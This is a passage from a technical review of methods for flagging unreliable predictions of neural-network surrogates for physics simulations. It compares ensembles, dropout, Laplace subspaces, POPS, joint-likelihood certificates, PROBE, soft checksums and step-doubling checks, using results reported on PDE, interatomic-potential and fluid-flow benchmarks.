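Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, found the same pattern inside neural operators. They trained ten neural operators on solutions of the heat equation with diffusivities between 1 and 5. For every input, the values in the internal layers differed from one network to another. For familiar diffusivities, the last layer turned these differing values into nearly identical solutions, but for diffusivities between 7 and 8 the differences remained in the output. The true solution lay within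 three standard deviations of the ensemble's mean, while the error bars of three methods that require less computation were too narrow to contain it.

Mouli and colleagues also trained networks on the Stefan problem, which describes a moving front such as the edge of melting ice. Outside the training range, a single network predicted a large false oscillation whose position depended on the random seed. An ensemble detects this kind of error best, because its members are wrong in different places and so disagree wherever one of them is wrong.

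### Cheaper substitutes

Running ten networks uses up part of the time that the surrogate was meant to save. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists alternatives that include dropout, efficient approximations of ensembles, and last-layer or single-pass methods.

Dropout switches off each node of a network at random with probability p, usually only during training, to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on for queries, so repeated passes of the same input through one network give different predictions. The spread of these predictions is the score. The user's choice of p affects the width of the error bars. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) widened the error bars of a carbon potential by raising p, but at 80 per cent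 the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve. They also tested a snapshot ensemble, which saves copies of one network at intervals late in its training. On familiar data, it performed much like an ensemble of separately trained networks.

DiverseNO, a method from Mouli and colleagues, uses one network with several last layers, or heads. Sharing the other layers makes the heads' predictions more alike, so the training loss rewards differences between the heads' weights:

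loss = average prediction error − λ × average squared distance between heads.

Mouli and colleagues set λ as high as they could while keeping the error on familiar data within 10 per cent of the best value. On three equations, the heads' spread followed the error about as well as a full ensemble's did, and 2 to 70 times better than the spread from other methods that need little compute. But their measure rescales the error bars before scoring them, so a good score means that the bars are wider where the errors are larger, though they may still be too narrow.

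An evidential network needs only one pass. Instead of a single prediction it outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over the output's mean and noise. The prediction is γ, and its variance is

β / (ν(α − 1)),

where ν acts like a count of the observations behind the prediction. No training example fixes the value of ν far from the data, so the network has to extrapolate its uncertainty just as it extrapolates its prediction.

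Last-layer methods treat the earlier layers as a fixed feature map z(x), which leaves a linear model on top. Bayesian regression gives the weights of this linear model a covariance matrix C, so the prediction has variance z(x)ᵀ C z(x). *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a linear approximation of the whole network. The last layer alone did about as well on regression, classification and language tasks, with much less computation.

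That result does not show how well either version works far from the data. A last-layer method was among those that failed for Mouli and colleagues. On the Stefan problem, its uncertainty was high at a place where the prediction was accurate and much lower at the false oscillation. Like latent distances, last-layer methods also cannot detect any difference between inputs that the features discard.

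### Uncertainty in a few directions

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, allow weights throughout the network to vary, but only along a few directions. They start from a trained network and measure the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. For a million weights, the curvature matrix has a trillion entries, so they compute only its products with vectors, which is enough to find the directions of strongest curvature. Along a direction with curvature λ_j, the weights follow a normal distribution with variance

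1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²),

where σ₀² is the prior variance. Sampling weights from this distribution and running the network with each sample gives a spread of predictions. Edeling and Coveney add directions one at a time until the 90 per cent error bars contain at least 90 per cent of a held-out calibration set.

The results depend heavily on β. In standard Bayesian inference it is N/σ², where N is the number of training points, so the variance shrinks as data accumulate. Edeling and Coveney use 1/σ², which gives the whole dataset the weight of one average point. On a simple one-dimensional function, their version needed two directions with either 50 or 1,000 training points. The standard version needed 31 directions with 50 points and 43 with 1,000, and the extra directions distorted the predictions. For a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, their version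 needed only three directions, while the standard version covered only about 60 per cent of the calibration set with 50 directions.

These tests do not show whether the method can detect unfamiliar inputs. Coverage was measured on the same calibration data used to decide when to stop adding directions, and neither regression test used inputs outside the training range. The method may also miss such inputs because it keeps the directions that the training data constrain most. In the example with x and x + 0.1x(x − 1)(x − 2), the disagreement at x = 5 came from a term that the data did not constrain at all.

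### Five methods on one surrogate

*Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these methods on a surrogate for the molecular part of a fluid simulation. In the surrogate, an autoencoder compresses the velocity field into a latent vector, and a recurrent network predicts the next latent vector in time. The surrogate's training data came from the vortices behind a cylinder.

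The test used three unfamiliar datasets: a region of the same flow where the vortices die out, Couette flow (simple shear flow between two parallel plates), and random numbers. The table gives the AUROC for separating each from familiar data. Ebert and colleagues tested all five methods on the autoencoder, then tested the best three on the full surrogate.

| Method | Part tested | Decaying vortices | Couette flow | Random numbers |
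|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of six | autoencoder | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process | autoencoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Evidential | autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Dropout | autoencoder | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Last-layer Laplace | autoencoder | 0.49 | below 0.05 | 0.68 |
| Ensemble of six | full surrogate | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Gaussian process | full surrogate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
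| Evidential | full surrogate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The ensemble was a strong baseline on the autoencoder alone but did little better than chance on two of the three datasets once the recurrent network was added. Ebert and colleagues trained all the recurrent networks on the latent vectors of a single autoencoder, then paired them with different autoencoders. This mismatch probably made the ensemble members disagree regardless of the input. Training each pair together might restore the ensemble's performance.

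The Gaussian process's scores are probably too favourable, because Ebert and colleagues chose its kernel and length scale by searching for the settings that best separated the familiar data from the unfamiliar. These AUROCs also measure how well a detector identifies unfamiliar data rather than wrong predictions. Ebert and colleagues note that a Gaussian process may flag flows that differ in structure but are still predictable, and Couette flow is a plausible example.

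The settings may partly explain two of the weak results. The dropout probability was only 0.001, to protect accuracy, so very few nodes were switched off in any pass. The Laplace method, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, used at most 30 weights from the last layer. Its AUROC near zero on Couette flow means it was almost always more confident on this unfamiliar flow than on familiar data.

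### Stretched carbon and solid silicon

Two studies of interatomic potentials compared ensemble spread with error. Kurniawan and colleagues trained potentials on quantum-mechanical data for graphene, graphite and diamond. They built ensembles of 100 models in four ways: different starting weights, resampled training data, dropout, and snapshots saved during training. On held-out data of the same kind, the average spread and the average error were similar in size, and the choice of method made little difference.

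They then compressed and stretched perfect crystals by 10 per cent, or 20 per cent for graphene and graphite. As the crystals left the training range, the spread rose at first, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four methods. SchNet, a potential with a different architecture, showed similar overconfidence. For stretched diamond, the predicted energy flattened where the true energy rises, yet the spread stayed small.

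Kurniawan and colleagues investigated the network's activation function as a possible cause. It levels off for large inputs, which could make all the members insensitive to further changes in the input. The activations had reached their limits in highly compressed graphene, but they had also done so near the normal crystal spacing, where the model is accurate, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

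A falling spread is worse for detection than the flat variance of a Gaussian process, because a query that starts beyond the region of high spread may not trigger an alarm. A slowly compressed crystal can trigger one as it passes through that region.

Lu and colleagues trained their 30 networks on liquid silicon, whose atoms take many different arrangements, and tested them on solids. For crystals, the error was up to about five times the spread of the networks' predictions. The ensemble also predicted the wrong crystal structure to be the most stable. For a vacancy (a missing atom), the energy error stayed near 1 electronvolt as the surrounding atoms relaxed, while the spread changed by more than a factor of two, so multiplying the spread by a constant would not give a reliable error bar.

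A strict threshold would not have helped much either. Lu and colleagues considered raising an alarm whenever the spread exceeded its maximum on liquid silicon. That threshold would have flagged every kind of solid they tested, including one crystal structure for which the predictions were quite accurate. Another structure with a similar spread had much larger errors.

### Misspecification

An ensemble can also fail where training data are plentiful. Refitting the earlier straight line to the same runs of y = x² always gives the same line, so the ensemble's spread is zero however large its error is.

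Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* why Bayesian inference misses this error too. It gives each setting θ of the model's parameters a probability proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−N L(θ) / ε²),

where L(θ) is the average squared error on the N training points and ε is the assumed noise. Take two settings that both fit badly, with L equal to 1.0ε² and 1.1ε². With equal priors, the better one is e^(0.1N) times as probable. That is a factor of about 22,000 for 100 training points, and it grows with more data, so almost all the probability ends up on one poor setting.

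Perez and colleagues use a method called POPS (pointwise optimal parameter sets). For each training point, it finds the parameters that match that point exactly while minimizing the error on the rest of the data. It then draws the smallest box around these parameter settings and samples an ensemble uniformly from the box. If no single setting fits every point, the box keeps a nonzero width however much data is added.

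For the straight line a + bx, matching the point at x = 0 gives y = 0, and matching the point at x = 1 gives y = 0.5 + 0.5x. Repeating this for every point from −1 to 1 gives a box in which a runs from 0 to 0.5 and b from −0.5 to 0.5. The range of the ensemble's predictions contains the true value everywhere between −1 and 1, though only just at x = 1, where the range is −0.5 to 1 and the true value is 1. At x = 3 the range is −1.5 to 2, but the true value is 9. POPS accounts for a model that is too simple for its training data, but its bounds are not guaranteed to hold outside the training range.

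For tungsten, Perez and colleagues trained a potential on 7,000 energies and about 123,000 force components from a deliberately varied set of structures. They then sampled 500 models from the box. On held-out structures, the true value fell outside the full range of predictions for 2.1 per cent of energies and 3.3 per cent of forces. The range also contained the reference values for the crystal, defect and surface properties they calculated, though the training data included none of these explicitly. But some error bars were very wide. For surface energies, the standard deviation was about four times the actual error.

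They also applied the method to MACE-MPA-0, a neural-network potential for a wide range of materials. They left the network unchanged and fitted a linear correction for its energy errors, using 256 features that the network computes for each atom. They fitted the correction on half of a database covering 89 elements and tested it on the other half, where about 1 per cent of energies fell outside the predicted range. MACE-MPA-0 had already been trained on that database, so the test used familiar data.

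### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Disagreement between ensemble members is stronger evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. If two members' predictions differ by 10, at least one is wrong by 5 or more, although their mean may still be right. Agreement puts no limit on the error, because the members may all be wrong in the same way.

How much agreement is worth depends on how far the members share their errors. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part common to all members and an independent part of its own. Averaging over many members removes the independent parts but leaves the common one, while the spread contains only the independent parts. If ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, then for a large ensemble

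typical error of the mean / typical spread ≈ √(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

The spread matches the error when ρ, the correlation between the members' errors, is 0.5. Lu and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.85 for their networks on liquid silicon, which gives an error 2.4 times the spread. Any constant error shared by all the members would make the total error larger, because the correlation does not include it. Training the networks on different random subsets of the liquid data did not lower the correlation, which was then about 0.88.

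Agreement is therefore good evidence when the members' mistakes are largely independent, as with the false oscillations that moved with the random seed, but weak evidence when the members share a gap in the training data or an architecture that cannot represent the code's output. Training more members with new random seeds does not remove either cause. Members with different architectures, or trained on data from different sources, should share fewer errors.

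A user can estimate ρ from runs of the code held back for testing, but the estimate applies only to inputs like the ones in those runs. The carbon ensembles' spreads were close to their errors on held-out data, but the ensembles still failed on compressed crystals. The user has to run the code on at least a few inputs in a new region to find out whether agreement among the models indicates a small error there.

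## Detectors trained to recognise unreliable predictions

A distance score does not use the code's outputs, and an ensemble's spread does not use the surrogate's errors on runs where the correct output is known. Two recent detectors learn from this information. The joint-likelihood certificate uses a second model that has learned what correct input-output pairs look like. PROBE uses a small classifier that has learned which internal states of a surrogate are associated with large errors.

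### The joint-likelihood certificate

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) develops a certificate for surrogates that predict whole fields, such as the velocity of a fluid at every point of a grid. The user trains the surrogate s on pairs of inputs x and code outputs y, then trains a diffusion model on the same pairs. For a new input x*, the surrogate predicts s(x*), and the diffusion model is used to compute the log-likelihood of the input and prediction together, log p(x*, s(x*)). A low value means that the training data contain few pairs similar to this one.

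A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data. Image generators use one to turn pure noise into a picture step by step. Running the steps in the other direction turns a data point into noise, which makes it possible to calculate the density of the training data at that point. Write z for the pair (x, y) and f for the velocity at which the model moves z towards noise between time 0 and time T. Then

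log p(z₀) = log p_T(z_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f(z_t, t) dt.

The first term on the right is the density of the noise where the path ends, which has a known formula. The integral adds up how much the flow spreads neighbouring points along the path. If it spreads them a lot, they started close together, so the density at the start was high. Raonić and colleagues estimate this spreading with random vectors. Two vectors worked as well as 32 and reduced the calculation time on one graphics card from 0.21 to 0.02 seconds per query.

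The certificate raises an alarm if the log-likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a sample of 32 training cases. In the tests, a prediction counts as bad if its error exceeds the 95th percentile of the errors on those cases.

### From likelihood to error

Training makes the surrogate's average error small, and this average weights each error by the density of the training data:

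∫ error(x, y) × p(x, y) dx dy = ε.

If ε is small, the product of error and density must be small almost everywhere, so a large error can survive only where the density is low. Raonić and colleagues express this as

log(error) ≤ α log ε − log p(x*, s(x*)) + a small term,

where α is between 0 and 1. Each drop of 1 in the log-likelihood raises the limit on the error by a factor of e, about 2.7.

The likelihood sets only an upper limit on the error. A high likelihood implies a small error, but the error can also be small when the likelihood is low, so false alarms are to be expected. When Raonić and colleagues tested the certificate on a surrogate for the wave equation, 10.5 per cent of all cases were false alarms and 4.0 per cent were bad predictions that it missed.

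Even the upper limit is heuristic, because its derivation assumes that the surrogate generalises well to data like its training data, that the diffusion model estimates the density accurately, and that the log density changes smoothly with the output. A deterministic code violates the last assumption, because each input has exactly one correct output and every other output has a density of zero. The diffusion model spreads the density into a band around the correct outputs, so how quickly the likelihood falls as a prediction gets worse depends partly on the diffusion model. The inequality also holds with high probability only for queries drawn from the training distribution, so this guarantee doesn't cover the queries that most need checking. Raonić and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in practice and rely on experiments to support the method.

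### Why the likelihood of the input is not enough

The joint log-likelihood has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x).

The first part, like the density scores described earlier, measures how familiar the input is. The second measures how well the output fits the input.

Raonić and colleagues illustrate the second part with a function that oscillates slowly for negative x and very fast for positive x. They trained a small network on 5,000 points spread evenly from −1 to 1. It fitted the slow half well, but its predictions on the fast half collapsed towards the average. The input density is the same in both halves, so it can't be used to detect this difference in accuracy. The diffusion model couldn't fit the fast oscillation either, and spread its probability over nearly the whole output range from −1 to 1, giving a density of about 0.5. On the slow half it stayed close to the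 curve. If its probability there were spread over a band 0.1 wide, the density would be about 10, and the log-likelihood would be about 3 higher than on the fast half.

The same thing happened with a surrogate for the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern fluid flow. Raonić and colleagues trained it on 18,000 simulations that started from three families of flow, then tested it on those families and three others. The table gives one randomly chosen example from each family.

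| Initial flow | In the training set | Error | Joint log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian | no | 0.012 | 5.59 |
| Shear layer | yes | 0.019 | 5.48 |
| Piecewise-constant vorticity | no | 0.020 | 5.51 |
| Gaussian vortices | yes | 0.037 | 5.47 |
| Moderate sines | no | 0.078 | 5.26 |
| Sines | yes | 0.451 | 4.99 |

The certificate flagged the two sine flows and passed the other four. The surrogate had trained on the sines family but would need many more simulations to predict it accurately. A perfect out-of-distribution detector, by Guérin and colleagues' definition, would have passed the sine flows because they were in the training set, and flagged the Brownian and piecewise-constant flows, which the surrogate predicts well.

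The likelihood of the input alone did not correlate with error on this test set, and was highest for the sines. When used to flag unreliable predictions, it was right in 40.4 per cent of cases, compared with 48 to 49 per cent for four other scores computed from the inputs with a diffusion model, and 94.7 per cent for the joint likelihood. Accepting every prediction would have been right about two-thirds of the time if the six families were equally common, because the large errors come from two of them.

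Raonić and colleagues set the threshold using only the Gaussian and shear-layer flows, which probably helped the certificate here. Including the sines would have lowered the median and increased the standard deviation, so more bad predictions might have passed. A user copying this choice has to find out which training cases the surrogate has failed to learn. The basic rule leaves out this step, though it requires no new runs of the code.

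### Tests on five datasets

Raonić and colleagues compared the certificate with four other scores computed from the same kind of joint diffusion model. These scores measure properties of the path from data to noise, such as its curvature, without calculating the density. The table gives the share of cases that each method classified correctly.

| Dataset | Joint likelihood | Four other joint scores |
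|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.855 | 0.862 to 0.892 |
| Piecewise-constant flows | 0.994 | 0.988 to 0.989 |
| Mixed flows | 0.947 | 0.786 to 0.788 |
| Humidity | 0.956 | 0.922 to 0.989 |
| Brain tumours | 0.743 | 0.727 to 0.789 |
| Average | 0.899 | 0.857 to 0.886 |

The certificate's lead comes from the mixed flows, the six families described above. Without them, the certificate would average 0.887, and three of the other four scores would average 0.905 to 0.910. The evidence for including the prediction in the score is stronger than the evidence for using likelihood. On the mixed flows, including the prediction raised the other scores from about 0.49 to 0.79. Raonić and colleagues compared input and joint scores only on that dataset.

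The shift in the wave test was fairly small. In training, each initial wave had 20 to 28 active modes in each direction and a decay rate between 0.75 and 0.85. The test waves had 16 to 32 modes and rates between 0.675 and 0.925, so about a fifth of them were still within both training ranges.

The humidity surrogate learned 12-hour forecasts from South American weather data for 2016 to 2021, and Raonić and colleagues tested it on data for 2023. The certificate flagged all the African and Asian cases and most of those from Australia and Oceania. Errors were also larger outside South America, so a detector that recognised only the continent would have done well on these large shifts too.

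On the waves, the certificate's AUROC was 0.955 for a surrogate trained with dropout. Monte Carlo dropout reached at most 0.642 on the same surrogate, and a version that adapts the dropout rate reached 0.816. The comparison did not include a deep ensemble.

In the brain-scan test, the task was to mark the pixels that show a tumour, and most pixels show none. An ordinary diffusion model often gave its highest likelihoods to predictions that missed the tumour entirely. Raonić and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the background pixels during training. The same problem might arise with a surrogate for a mostly uniform flow with one thin shock wave, because a prediction without the shock would be right almost everywhere.

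Likelihoods also cannot be compared between surrogates. On the waves, one network had higher likelihoods than two others but also larger errors, so the certificate cannot be used to choose the best surrogate.

If users can run the code about 64 times on the new kind of input, they can fit an exponential curve that converts the likelihood into an error estimate. For the examples in the flow table, the estimated error was 0.024 for the piecewise-constant flow (true error 0.020) and 0.578 for the sines (true error 0.451).

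### PROBE

In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) train a detector, PROBE, directly on the surrogate's errors. They argue that predicting the size of an error is needlessly hard because the decision that follows is usually binary, such as whether to accept a result or run the quantum-mechanical calculation. PROBE therefore predicts only whether the error is above or below a fixed boundary.

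The main test used AIMNet2, an interatomic potential for organic molecules trained on 20 million quantum-mechanical calculations. The researchers ran AIMNet2 on its own training molecules and compared its predicted energies with the known ones. The median error was 1.64 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). They labelled molecules with smaller errors "reliable" and the rest "unreliable".

AIMNet2 describes each atom's surroundings with a vector of 256 numbers. PROBE passes these vectors through a small network, then through an attention layer, which updates each atom's vector with a weighted mixture of the others. It summarises the molecule by the mean and the maximum of the updated vectors, appends the predicted energy and the number of atoms, and outputs a probability that the prediction is reliable. Training adjusts PROBE's 567,000 parameters and leaves AIMNet2 unchanged. PROBE adds less than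 1 per cent to the computation for each query.

On 3.76 million molecules that neither model had trained on, PROBE's label was right 71.6 per cent of the time. A user can also ignore every label whose probability is below a cutoff:

| Cutoff | Molecules covered | Correct labels | Mean error if labelled reliable (kcal/mol) | Mean error if labelled unreliable (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 71.6% | 1.19 | 4.21 |
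| 0.7 | 54.0% | 83.2% | 0.94 | 6.66 |
| 0.9 | 23.9% | 93.2% | 0.71 | 10.22 |
| 0.99 | 10.8% | 97.9% | 0.58 | 13.14 |

The accuracy and the other published scores imply that PROBE misses about 39 per cent of the unreliable predictions at the lowest cutoff. Some of its mistakes at this cutoff are harmless, since an error of 1.6 counts as reliable and one of 1.7 as unreliable. At a cutoff of 0.9, the scores imply that PROBE confidently labels only about 16 per cent of all molecules as reliable and about 8 per cent as unreliable, leaving the other 76 per cent without a confident label.

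### The comparison with an ensemble

Mehdi and colleagues also trained four AIMNet2 models and used the spread of their predictions as a detector. It was right for 57.6 per cent of the test molecules. A detector that always answered "reliable" would have been right for 60 per cent, the share of test molecules with errors below the boundary.

This comparison understates what the ensemble can do. Mehdi and colleagues set its threshold at the median spread, so it flagged half the molecules although only 40 per cent were unreliable. Flagging none would have classified 60 per cent of them correctly. The ensemble also had only four members, whereas the spread in the silicon study kept growing as members were added, up to about 30.

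Molecule size may also explain part of PROBE's lead. Mehdi and colleagues divided the ensemble's spread by the square root of the number of atoms to reduce the effect of size. But the labels use the error for the whole molecule, which tends to be larger for large molecules, and PROBE receives the number of atoms as an input. Testing a detector that used only the number of atoms would show how much of the 71.6 per cent comes from size.

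Still, the rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and the error, which does not depend on the threshold, was only 0.229. PROBE's lead is probably real, though smaller than the gap between 57.6 and 71.6 per cent suggests.

The same classifier design worked on a second potential, MACE-OFF23. PROBE was right for 80.5 per cent of 50,195 test molecules. At the 0.9 cutoff it covered 35.5 per cent of them and was right for 96.0 per cent of those. The boundary between reliable and unreliable predictions was 0.36 kcal/mol, the median training error of MACE-OFF23, so an error of 1 kcal/mol counts as unreliable for this potential but reliable for AIMNet2. This makes PROBE awkward to use with a fixed error tolerance. Moving the boundary away from the median makes the classifier much worse, and Mehdi and colleagues recommend changing the cutoff instead.

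PROBE covers only energies. *Orb-v3* (2025) describes a family of potentials with a similar built-in classifier that predicts the range each atom's force error falls into. The classifier trains alongside the potential, using the errors the potential makes during training, but does not influence the potential's weights.

### What each detector needs

| | Joint-likelihood certificate | PROBE |
|---|---|---|
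| Second model | diffusion model with 22 million parameters (waves) or 69 million (humidity) | classifier with 0.57 million parameters |
| Error labels | none for training | one for each training molecule |
| Access to the surrogate's internals | no | yes |
| Extra time per query | 0.02 to 0.21 seconds | less than 1% of the potential's own time |

The diffusion model is at least as large as the surrogate it checks, which had 22 million parameters for the waves and 42 million for humidity. But a user can reuse it when the surrogate changes, and Raonić and colleagues applied a single diffusion model to four wave surrogates. With PROBE, the user has to retrain the detector for each new potential, because both the internal vectors and the errors change.

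Both methods need the original training data or similar runs of the simulation code. Someone who downloads a large potential without its data could not build either detector, and Mehdi and colleagues list missing reference labels as a limitation for such models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) concludes that detectors trained on labelled examples tend to outperform those trained without labels, but only if the examples are accurate and cover the relevant cases.

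### When the detector leaves its own domain

A trained detector has a domain of trust too, and a query that lies outside the surrogate's domain may also lie outside the detector's. Suppose a classifier reads a single feature h, which ran from 0 to 1 in the training data, with larger errors at higher values. It might learn

P(unreliable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(h − 0.5))).

The classifier's estimate of the probability that the prediction is unreliable is 0.7 per cent at h = 0 and about 3 in 10 million at h = −1, a value that never occurred in training. The estimate falls as the input moves away from the training data in this direction, so a stricter cutoff would not catch the problem.

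*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that when a network is trained only on familiar data, only a few of its features separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and a detector generally cannot identify those features without unfamiliar examples. PROBE's labels identify the features that go with errors inside the training set. A new kind of molecule may differ in other features, or the potential's features may not retain the difference at all.

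The published tests of PROBE do not show how serious this problem is. The test molecules were new, but they were no harder than the training set. Errors were below the 1.64 boundary for 60 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent of the molecules that AIMNet2 had trained on. PROBE also labelled as reliable 82 per cent of a separate library of 2.4 million biologically relevant molecules, but Mehdi and colleagues had no reference energies to check those labels. They expect performance to fall for chemistry absent from the training data. They propose training on molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, then testing on molecules that contain heavy halogens or transition metals.

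*Orb-v3*, which uses a similar design, reports that its predicted error ranges correlate well with the average force error, even on out-of-distribution datasets. However, an average can hide individual atoms with large errors that the model predicted to be small.

Raonić and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled errors as a baseline for their certificate. They used 112 labelled cases from the test data, taken from only half of the test datasets where there were several. The classifier's accuracy averaged 0.617 and was 0.424 on the mixed flows. Use outside its own domain cannot be the only reason for the low accuracy, because it scored 0.545 on the waves, where the labelled cases and the test cases came from the same distribution. The classifier may not have learned the task at all from so few examples.

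The certificate has been tested on harder cases than PROBE has, including new families of flow and new continents. But its diffusion model was trained on the same runs as the surrogate, so its likelihoods far from those runs are also extrapolations.

A user of PROBE could first apply a latent-distance check to the vectors PROBE already takes as input, and ignore PROBE's label for any molecule too far from the training data. PROBE would then rank only molecules fairly similar to the training data, for which it has relevant training and distance alone predicts error only weakly.

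## Consistency and physics checks on the output

A user can sometimes tell that a prediction is wrong without knowing the right answer. If a surrogate predicts that a sealed vessel gains mass, some part of the prediction is wrong, however closely the input resembles the training data. The detectors in this section mostly check for such contradictions, either between two of the surrogate's outputs or between an output and a known equation.

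### Soft checksums

A checksum is an extra number sent with a message and calculated from the rest of it. If the receiver repeats the calculation and gets a different number, something has damaged the message. Lauer, Blake and Freund (2024), in *Soft Checksums to Flag Untrustworthy Machine Learning Surrogate Predictions*, apply the idea to a neural network with outputs y₁ to y_k. They add one more output, q, and train it to equal a fixed function C of the correct outputs, such as their sum. For a query, the score is

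|q − C(y₁, …, y_k)|,

calculated from the predicted outputs. On familiar inputs, q and the other outputs are all accurate, so they agree. On unfamiliar inputs, training no longer forces them to agree, and a large mismatch raises an alarm. The check takes almost no extra computation.

The choice of checksum function matters. In most regression networks the last layer is linear, so every output is a weighted sum of the same hidden features. If the weights for q equal the sum of the weights for the other outputs, a sum checksum holds for every input, so it can never raise an alarm. Least-squares training produces exactly these weights if it runs to completion and the data determine them. Lauer and colleagues also tested the sine of a scaled sum, a non-linear checksum that a linear layer cannot reproduce in this way.

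Their surrogate imitates Cretin, an atomic physics code that can take up to 90 per cent of the running time of a fusion simulation. The surrogate takes 87 inputs and predicts an absorption spectrum of 85 numbers. They kept one region of density and temperature out of the training data and set the threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of familiar cases. The table gives the share of unfamiliar cases that it did not flag.

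| Training loss | Missed with sum | Missed with sine |
|---|---|---|
| errors in the predictions and in q | 8.93% | 3.84% |
| plus a reward for mismatches on unfamiliar inputs | 4.76% | 1.64% |
| plus a penalty for mismatches on familiar inputs | 11.08% | 6.31% |
| plus both | 13.64% | 7.30% |

The reward uses random inputs 20 to 25 per cent outside the training ranges. It requires no runs of the simulation code, because the mismatch depends only on the network's outputs. The penalty unexpectedly made detection worse. Lauer and colleagues suggest that the penalty gives q two conflicting targets, the checksum of the true outputs and the checksum of the predicted ones. It may also lead the network to learn a rule that holds everywhere.

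These results are probably optimistic, because Lauer and colleagues tuned the settings on the same unfamiliar data they used for the test. They did not compare the checksum with any other detector. A straight line in the density-temperature plane separates the familiar cases from the unfamiliar ones, so a simple distance score might have done well too.

### Sensitivity to small changes

An older method checks how much the prediction changes when the input changes slightly. Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues developed it with the manufacturer Bombardier for aircraft design (*SmOOD*, 2022). Most of the simulated quantities vary smoothly with the design, so a surrogate whose output changes sharply is suspect.

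SmOOD makes small random changes to the query and calculates four numbers: the mean and variance of the change in output, and the sizes of the mean and variance of the gradient. A classifier then learns from held-out designs which combinations of these numbers go with large errors. Ben Braiek and colleagues call a design "out-of-distribution" if its error is unusually large, so SmOOD detects bad predictions whether or not the input resembles the training data.

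They tested it on three quantities:

| Quantity | Bad predictions caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 91% | 72% |
| Time to climb | 93% | 70% |
| Runway length needed | 73% | 76% |

For take-off weight and for runway length, only about 1 per cent of the 1,960 test designs had bad predictions, so each result depends on 22 or 23 cases. The training and test designs also came from the same sampling plan, so the results do not establish how well SmOOD works outside the design ranges.

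High sensitivity can be correct, since two nearly identical aircraft may have very different times to climb if one fails to take off. Low sensitivity can also be wrong, as with the flattened energy curve for stretched diamond.

### One long step against two half steps

Surrogates for systems that change over time have to satisfy a stricter condition. Predicting 64 steps ahead should give the same state as predicting 32 steps ahead and then another 32. If f(s, T) is the predicted state a time T after state s, the step-doubling score is

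‖f(s, T) − f(f(s, T/2), T/2)‖.

This check requires a network that accepts different values of T. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained theirs on horizons of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 steps. The check adds two passes through the network.

Suppose the surrogate's error is at most ε at both horizons, and the true system magnifies a difference between two states by at most L over the half step. The long prediction is then off by at most ε. The first half step also leaves an error of up to ε, which grows to at most Lε during the second half step, and the second prediction adds another ε. The score can therefore be at most

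ε + Lε + ε = (2 + L)ε.

A higher score means at least one of the predictions has an error above ε. But a low score puts no limit on the error. Suppose a quantity decays as e^(−t) and the surrogate has learned e^(−2t). After one unit of time, the surrogate predicts 0.14, but the true value is 0.37. Two half steps also give 0.14, so the score is zero. When Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only to be self-consistent, the networks learned to return their input unchanged, which almost eliminated the mismatch without improving the predictions.

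Step-doubling was tested on the Oregonator (a model of an oscillating chemical reaction with moving fronts), a gas flow with shocks, and a ball bouncing in a box. Predictions with errors in the top quarter counted as bad. On the Oregonator, the AUROC for detecting these was 0.64 to 0.77 within the trained horizon of 64 steps, 0.81 to 0.97 beyond it up to 128 steps, and 0.71 to 0.86 at 160 steps.

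Within the trained horizon, the surrogate's errors on the Oregonator are small and similar, which makes them hard to rank, so the higher scores beyond that horizon do not mean that the surrogate is more reliable there. The scores may fall at 160 steps because the full-step and half-step predictions both extrapolate. At 128 steps, each half step is 64, the longest horizon in training, but at 160 steps each is 80.

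Lakshmanan and Chopra report an average AUROC of 0.82 for step-doubling over nine tests on familiar data, compared with 0.77 for an ensemble of three networks. When they retrained each surrogate from three random seeds, the gas-flow scores on the same tests fell from 0.92–0.98 to 0.72–0.78, and the overall average fell to 0.77, the same as the ensemble's. The main advantage of step-doubling is therefore that it requires training only one network.

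The check failed for balls with unfamiliar gravity and bounciness, where the AUROC fell to 0.44 at 16 steps, slightly worse than chance. Lakshmanan and Chopra attribute this to errors in the number of bounces, which depend little on step length.

### Conservation checks

A conservation check calculates a quantity that should stay constant, such as total mass or energy, from both the input and the prediction, and uses the difference as its score. On the bouncing ball, the change in energy had an average AUROC of 0.80, against 0.86 for step-doubling. The change in momentum had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, because each bounce reverses part of the ball's momentum even when the prediction is perfect. A user has to choose a quantity that the simulated system conserves, or account for any of it that enters or leaves the system.

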